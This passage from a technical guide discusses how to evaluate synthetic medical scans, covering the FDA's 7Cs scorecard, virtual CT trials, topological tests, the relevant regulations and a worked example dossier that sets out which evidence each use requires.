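The protocol described so far always ends with testing on real patients' scans. Testing an existing device or algorithm on synthetic scans removes that safeguard, so errors in the scans become errors in the result. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (2024) describes synthetic examples as a way to check comparative trends quickly and potentially to support evaluations of safety and effectiveness. The second use has much stricter requirements. In Tushar and colleagues' experiment, one generator's scans made a nodule detector look much worse than it was, while another's made the same detector look slightly better than it was.

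A result from synthetic scans carries over to patients only if the algorithm responds to a synthetic scan as it would to a real scan of a similar patient. Evaluators who have both kinds of scan can check this by running the algorithm on real and synthetic sets with the same mix of cases and requiring the difference in sensitivity to lie within a margin fixed beforehand, such as five percentage points either way. Even if sensitivity came out at exactly 80% on both sets, they would need about 350 cancers in each for a 90% confidence interval for the difference to fit inside that margin.

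The labels must also be correct, so a scan labelled as containing a nodule must contain one. The synthetic patients must resemble the people the device will be used on, including in the characteristics that make it fail, and the algorithm must not have been trained on the same patients as the generator. If the generator was trained only on scans from older scanners, its training data contain no information about a new scanner's noise or resolution.

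Physical simulation deals with some of these problems. In the kind of virtual clinical trial that the *AAPM Task Group 234 Report* covers for breast imaging, researchers build digital breasts and calculate the images a scanner would make of them. The report lists better reproducibility, less radiation for patients and a more clearly defined truth among the advantages. Researchers know the truth because they put the tumour there themselves. A generative model offers realistic variety with fewer resources but doesn't guarantee that the truth about each image is known, so its output needs the lesion checks described earlier.

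A large synthetic test looks more precise than it is. Suppose a generator that learned what a cancer looks like from 200 patients makes 20,000 scans, each showing a cancer, and a detector finds 80% of the cancers. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point. But all the generator's information about the cancer comes from 200 people, and a test on 200 real cancers would have a margin of about 5.5 points. The extra scans precisely measure how well the detector finds the generator's version of the disease, but they add little information about the disease itself.

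### A virtual trial on synthetic CT

Killeen and colleagues tested whether synthetic whole-body CTs could predict an algorithm's failure before hospitals used it. They trained one network to estimate body fat and another to estimate muscle mass, each as a percentage of body weight. They chose training patients in whom body volume predicted these percentages well, so the networks learned to rely on volume. They then tested the networks on real patients with the same pattern and on others with a different one.

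| Average error on real scans, in percentage points | Same pattern | Different pattern | Different pattern, predicted by reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body fat | 1.20 | 3.66 | 1.31 |
| Muscle mass | 1.43 | 5.54 | 1.65 |

The researchers treat an error of up to about two points as acceptable and one above three as serious. Both networks would have passed a test on familiar patients but failed on the others. The last column shows a conventional forecast, which did not predict this failure at all. It takes the errors on familiar patients and gives more weight to patients who resemble the new group in age, sex, height and weight.

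The team then generated synthetic patients with the same age, sex, height and weight as the real ones in each group. Errors on these were below two points for the familiar pattern and above three for the other, so the synthetic trial correctly showed that errors are larger on the unfamiliar pattern. A hospital that knows only the demographics of its patients could run the same check before buying such software.

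Predicting the size of the errors took an extra step. Two people of the same age, sex, height and weight can have different amounts of fat, so the synthetic groups did not reproduce the pattern exactly. The distributions of errors matched closely only after the researchers discarded synthetic patients who did not fit the intended relationship between volume and body composition. They could do this because they knew which relationship caused the failure, but a hospital facing an unknown weakness would not know which patients to discard. The close agreement is therefore weaker evidence about real use than the simpler warning is. The tests comparing real and synthetic errors gave p-values above 0.3, which means only that they found no clear difference. The researchers wrongly interpreted these values as a high probability that both sets of errors came from the same distribution.

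According to Killeen's team, the main condition is that the generator must have been trained on scans of patients like those in the target population. The trial also depended on quantities that a program can measure on any CT, since the correct answers for both real and synthetic patients came from automatic tissue outlines. Testing a detector for a rare tumour would be harder, because the generator would have to draw the tumour correctly and the evaluator would have to confirm that the drawing was correct.

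### A statistical test for trial images

*Building trust in AI-generated health data* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports on a tool that Yulia Gel, a statistician at Virginia Tech, and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They want to know whether a clinical trial on synthetic data would reach the same conclusions as one on people. Their method combines statistics with computational topology, which describes images by the shapes in them, such as separate regions and holes, instead of comparing voxels.

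The standard technique in computational topology is persistent homology. A program gradually lowers a brightness threshold and records when each region appears and when it merges with a brighter one. In a hypothetical row of five voxels with values of 10, 90, 40, 70 and 20, one region appears at 90 and another at 70, and the two merge at 40. The region that appeared at 70 lasted for 30 units of brightness. Grain produces many short-lived regions, while an organ or tumour produces long-lived ones. In two or three dimensions the program also records holes, so it can pick up a bright ring around a dark tumour centre wherever the ring lies in the image. Each scan is reduced to a list of these lifetimes, and a statistical test can check whether the lists from real and synthetic scans differ by more than chance allows.

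Gel's team tested its method on synthetic and real mammograms at different radiation doses, and is discussing with the FDA how to adapt it for evaluating devices before and after they reach the market. Mammograms are flat images, so the method would need separate validation on CT or MRI volumes. A shape-based description could catch faults that FID misses, such as a broken ligament or a ring that does not close. But it could overlook a uniform error in brightness, because adding 50 HU to every voxel leaves the lifetimes unchanged.

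William & Mary's *Making medical images make sense* (2025) describes another statistical method, which researchers used to identify systematic gaps between synthetic and real medical images. They also designed a mathematical transformation that brings the synthetic images closer to the real ones. An evaluator should repeat the lesion and task tests after any such correction.

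## Recording the evidence and deciding for each use

A hospital that receives a synthetic dataset may get an FID and a few sample images but no information about lesions or copies. Scientists at the FDA have proposed a standard record that would show such gaps. The record can't establish whether the scans are good enough, because that depends on how the hospital wants to use them.

### The seven Cs

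*Scorecard for synthetic medical data evaluation* (Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2025) groups the evidence under seven criteria, the 7Cs, and provides a template for reporting them. Zamzmi and colleagues published a second article on the criteria in August 2026. In November 2026, Kahaki and colleagues, also at the FDA, released the ScoreCard Toolkit, free software that computes many of the scores.

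| Criterion | What it covers | What the toolkit reports |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence | How closely the synthetic set matches real scans | Three measures of the gap between their feature values |
| Coverage | How much of the real variety the synthetic set reproduces | Spread of each set and the overlap between them |
| Constraint | Whether scans respect anatomical and clinical limits | Constraint violation rate |
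| Completeness | Whether labels, header fields and clinical details needed for the task are present | Share of expected fields present and share of values missing |
| Consistency | Whether quality is stable across patient groups and over time | Differences in completeness between groups |
| Comprehension | Whether users can understand how the developer made the scans | Answers to six questions about the documentation |
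| Compliance | Privacy, file formats and legal requirements | No score |

FID and SSIM measure congruence. Copying of training patients falls under compliance, which the toolkit leaves to the dataset's provider, so a dataset made up entirely of copies could score well on every metric in the report. The toolkit also checks consistency more narrowly than Zamzmi's team originally defined it. Their definition covers whether every aspect of quality is maintained across groups, but the toolkit compares only how complete each group's accompanying information is. That comparison would be unaffected if scans of women were blurrier than scans of men.

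Completeness is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect how the images look. In one demonstration on microscope images of tissue, the synthetic set generally matched the real one well, but 44% of its accompanying data was missing, compared with 12% for the real set. A realistic synthetic chest CT may be useless for training a nodule detector if it has no record of slice thickness or nodule location.

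The template has separate sections for task tests and reader studies. An earlier version of the paper, *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting* (Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024), recommends starting with the 7Cs, which can reveal problems before anyone trains a task model, and then running the task test and having experts inspect the images. This order avoids having to retrain models when a problem is found late.

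### A narrow set of head CTs

Kahaki and colleagues tried the toolkit on 1,800 real CT angiograms of the head, which are scans taken after injecting a dye that brightens the arteries. They compared these with two sets of 1,000 simulated scans, one with the dye and one without. A physics simulator, not a generative model, produced both sets from a detailed digital model of one head, in which the researchers varied the ring of arteries at the base of the brain.

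The scores compared average brightness in the two groups. For the set with dye, cosine similarity was 0.032, where 1 is a perfect match. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.956, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The earth mover's distance, which measures how far the values of one set would have to move to match the other, was 0.346. The set without dye had almost no similarity to the real scans. On a feature plot, both simulated sets formed tight clusters inside the much larger area that the real scans occupied. The researchers describe coverage as low but give no figure for it in the text.

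The real scans came from five manufacturers, with slices from about 0.5 to 10 mm thick and X-ray tube voltages from 70 to 150 kilovolts. A single simulated head can't reproduce that range, so the result is plausible, but it is less informative about the cause. The set without dye was bound to score badly against scans in which dye had brightened the arteries, and the scores for the other set are based on one feature. The researchers also didn't report how two groups of real scans score against each other. The toolkit correctly flagged a problem, but an evaluator would need the direct checks of tissue values and scanner settings to find out what was missing.

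### Why the toolkit has no pass marks

Zamzmi's team gave an example of how a pass mark might work. If real patients had a coverage score of 80% to 85%, a synthetic set scoring at least 80% could count as good, one from 70% to 80% as moderate, and anything lower as low. The team also suggested combining the scores within each criterion into one, while still reporting the individual scores.

Kahaki and colleagues decided against fixed pass marks because, they argue, the meaning of a score depends on the type of scan, the features, the intended use and how much the measured property matters clinically. They are still studying how the scores relate to task performance, and until that is known any pass mark would be a guess. They also state that their findings do not necessarily represent the FDA's official position, so a developer can't present a good scorecard as FDA approval.

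There is no universal pass mark, but a hospital can set its own before seeing any results. For example, it could decide to reject a synthetic set if a detector finds fewer than 70% of the small nodules requested in that set but more than 80% of those in the matching real scans. That limit would make sense for a nodule detector but would be irrelevant to a program that measures the heart.

### Another way to divide the evidence

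*Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, a 2026 article on computer models of patients, recommends reporting at least fidelity, usefulness for training (utility) and privacy risk. For scans made to order, a suitable list also includes diversity, fairness and condition adherence, which means that the scan shows what the user requested.

The six-part list gives condition adherence and utility more prominence than the 7Cs do. If a user asks for a lung scan with a nodule and gets a healthy lung, the scan can satisfy every anatomical rule and pass the constraint check, yet fail on condition adherence. Utility has a section in the scorecard template but is not one of the seven criteria. The 7Cs do include documentation and missing information, which the shorter list omits. Zamzmi's team partly addresses condition adherence by recommending local checks around lesions as well as checks of whole scans,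 though the user has to decide to make them.

Fairness corresponds roughly to consistency across patient groups. It is one of the principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but according to *Synthetic data in medicine* (2025) it has no clear legal definition. An evaluator should therefore report the differences between groups, not just state that a dataset is fair.

*Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI* also defines desirable properties of synthetic data and introduces SAMe, a score for choosing between versions of a generator. SAMe combines voxel-level scores with scores of how similar images look. The combined score may help a developer decide when to stop training, but a hospital needs the separate scores.

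### What regulators require and what they advise

Most of the binding rules cover medical devices and personal data in general, and apply whether or not a company uses synthetic scans. In the United States, a company needs FDA clearance or approval before selling most AI for medical imaging. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation has required clinical evidence since May 2021, and the GDPR has protected patients' data since May 2018. The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 require manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale.

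The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also consider whether synthetic data would be enough before they use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

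It is less clear whether the GDPR covers synthetic scans. The real scans used to train a generator are personal data unless they have been anonymised, and a synthetic near-copy that identifies a patient would probably count too. Mitchell and Redrup Hill report in *Are synthetic health data personal data* that developers and regulators question how far synthetic health data in general remain personal.

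Guidance has less force, since even final FDA guidance creates no legally enforceable responsibilities, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime advises companies to describe how independent the test data are from the development data, how they established the correct answers, and how well the data represent patients, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Reveals AI Development Cheat Sheet via Draft Guidances*. Synthetic scans make all three harder to describe. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, but the agency has made finishing it a priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

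The FDA's device director, Michelle Tarver, has said that AI must learn from data that reflect the intended patients and that companies should validate it in those patients, according to MedTech Dive. A company that tested its device only on synthetic scans would struggle to meet the validation expectation. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that contain generative AI. The paper addresses a different problem from using synthetic scans to build or test an ordinary device, and MedTech Dive notes that it is not new policy or guidance.

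A more detailed UK document, *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), presents the views of experts convened by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and the PHG Foundation, a health policy charity. Reich, Mitchell and colleagues state that it is not official MHRA guidance and does not cover synthetic imaging, though some of its principles may inform later guidance on imaging.

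They distinguish four levels of reliance on synthetic data:

1. adding it to an already large real dataset;
2. using it with expert knowledge or models of how a disease works, to fill gaps;
3. extending a limited real dataset by generating more cases like those in it;
4. relying mainly on synthetic data.

Reliance on synthetic data should generally fall as the device's risk rises, and the data should add to established evidence, not replace it. Reich and colleagues also advise medical device developers to put fidelity ahead of privacy measures such as differential privacy when generating data, and to protect patients by restricting access. A hospital that followed this advice could produce a dataset that is suitable for a regulator to examine but unsafe to publish. For research use, the UK's NHS digital regulations service advises teams to assess whether someone could identify patients from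 synthetic data, including through membership attacks.

The FDA also funds research on the subject, and its *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* lists projects on simulated CT of bleeding in children's heads and on evaluating synthetic data beyond similarity scores. The stated goal is to study the possibilities and limits of adding synthetic data to patient data, so a company can't cite the programme as permission to add it.

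### Evidence needed for each use

*AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (2026) reports that the field has no unified standard for judging synthetic data. The table below therefore combines the evidence in the preceding sections and is not an official standard.

| Use | Necessary | Helpful | Fault that should stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging a training set | Task test on real held-out patients, with subgroup results; check that labelled lesions are present | FID, coverage, subgroup counts, copy search | Many labelled lesions missing; a subgroup loss above the limit set beforehand |
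| Sharing scans instead of patients' data | Search against all training patients, tested with planted copies; legal review; same conclusions from the planned analysis on real and synthetic scans | Membership attacks; subgroup counts | Copies in the set for release; a detector that misses planted copies |
| Testing a device or algorithm | Correct labels; results that match those on real scans within a fixed margin; the right mix of patients; separate training patients for the generator and the algorithm | Sharpness, noise and coverage measurements | Missing or invented lesions; shared training patients |
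| Replacing a scan the patient did not have | Comparison with real scans of the same patients, lesion by lesion; dose calculation for radiotherapy; clinical evaluation | SSIM or MS-SSIM; radiologists' separate descriptions of both scans | Erased or invented findings, or wrong tissue values, that would change care |

Image scores are only in the "helpful" column, because each necessary item tests something that can go wrong while those scores stay good.

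The necessary evidence is only a minimum. For example, a company that passes every test in the third row still has to convince a regulator to accept any synthetic results in its application.

### One dossier, several decisions

In an invented example, a developer offers 2,000 synthetic chest CTs from a generator trained on 1,500 patients. Each scan comes with a mask for every nodule the generator was asked to produce. To test the nodules, the developer also made synthetic versions of real scans from held-out patients, using the same nodule masks, and ran the same detector on the real and synthetic scans.

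| Check | Synthetic scans | Real scans |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the edge between skin and air | 1.9 mm | 1.8 mm |
| Noise in the liver | 21 HU | 22 HU |
| Average pairwise MS-SSIM | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Coverage, 500 scans against 500, k = 5 | 95% | 97% |
| Nodules of 6 mm or more found | 135 of 150 (90%) | 138 of 150 (92%) |
| Nodules under 6 mm found | 60 of 200 (30%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Confirmed copies of training patients | 24 of 2,000 | – |

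The first four rows look favorable. The synthetic images are as sharp as real ones and vary as much, and their coverage score is close to the expected score for a perfect generator.

If the small nodules that the generator drew are as easy to find as real ones, the detector finds 80% of them. It found 60, so about 75 would be present and about 125 of the 200 would be missing or too faint to see.

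**Training a detector for small nodules.** The hospital should refuse the set, because more than half of the small-nodule labels would mark ordinary lung. Discarding the scans with small nodules would remove the wrong labels but leave small nodules underrepresented. The hospital could still try the remaining scans for training a detector of larger nodules, provided that a test on real patients shows a gain for larger nodules and no unacceptable loss for small ones.

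The same set may be useful for training a program to outline the lungs. A missing 5 mm nodule barely affects the outline of a lung, and copies of training scans do little harm if the hospital already holds those scans lawfully and keeps the synthetic ones in-house. The hospital still needs to check the lung masks and show that the program does better on real held-out scans than it does with ordinary augmentation.

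**Publishing the scans.** The developer should not publish the scans, even after deleting the 24 copies it found. Its search caught 90% of the copies planted in a test, so the true number is probably about 27, and about three would remain. Releasing the generator would be worse, since another 10,000 scans from it could contain about 130 copies. The developer should remove repeated scans from the training data, retrain with augmentation, and search again with a second detector.

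**Testing a company's nodule detector.** The detector found 298 of 350 nodules (85%) on the real scans and 195 (56%) on their synthetic twins, so a tester who had only the synthetic scans would reject a good product. For larger nodules, the two results differ by only two percentage points. But if the tester treats the two sets as independent, the 90% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −7 to +3 points, which doesn't fit within a margin of five points either way. The tester needs more nodules before relying on a test limited to larger ones.

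**Replacing a patient's scan.** The dossier contains no evidence supporting this use. The generator can imitate a patient's organ and nodule positions, but nobody has tested whether it can predict that patient's CT from another scan. MS-SSIM between pairs of synthetic scans does not measure this.

If the developer fixed the small nodules but left the copies in, the set could become suitable for training a nodule detector in-house. The decision about publication would stay the same.

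### What to record and when to test again

The template of Zamzmi and colleagues covers the basic record: the dataset's version, size, labels and intended uses, the generation method, and the origin, patients, scanners and known limitations of the reference set. Repeating the checks requires more detail. For every score, the record should give the number of scans, the feature extractor and software version, the preprocessing, and the real-real baseline. It should also give the data range for SSIM, the value of k for coverage, and the threshold and share of planted copies found for a copy search. Failed checks and refused uses should be listed too, because the next team may not know that an earlier one found missing nodules.

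Each synthetic scan should also have a permanent identifier that links it to the generator version, the requested conditions and the random seed. If a radiologist later finds an impossible rib cage, the developer can trace the other scans made in the same way. Reich and colleagues also ask whether the generator was trained on earlier rounds of synthetic data, which will matter more as synthetic scans spread. Repeated training on generated data can degrade a model, so the developer should record how much of the generator's training set was synthetic.

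The tests to repeat depend on what has changed. If a developer retrains the generator or its autoencoder, the evaluator should repeat every check because the old results no longer apply. If the same model generates more scans, the evaluator should search again for copies and recount the subgroups. When a segmentation program or detector changes, the evaluator should first rerun it on the real scans, since the baseline may have changed. A hospital that buys a new scanner or starts treating children should compare its new patients with the reference set, then repeat the task test on real scans from those patients.

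When the evidence for a device relied on synthetic data, Reich and colleagues encourage the manufacturer to collect real performance data after the device goes on sale, over the five years before recertification, and to consider extra monitoring for any remaining uncertainty. For a nodule detector trained partly on synthetic scans, the most useful figure to track would be how many small nodules it misses in real patients, broken down by scanner and patient group.
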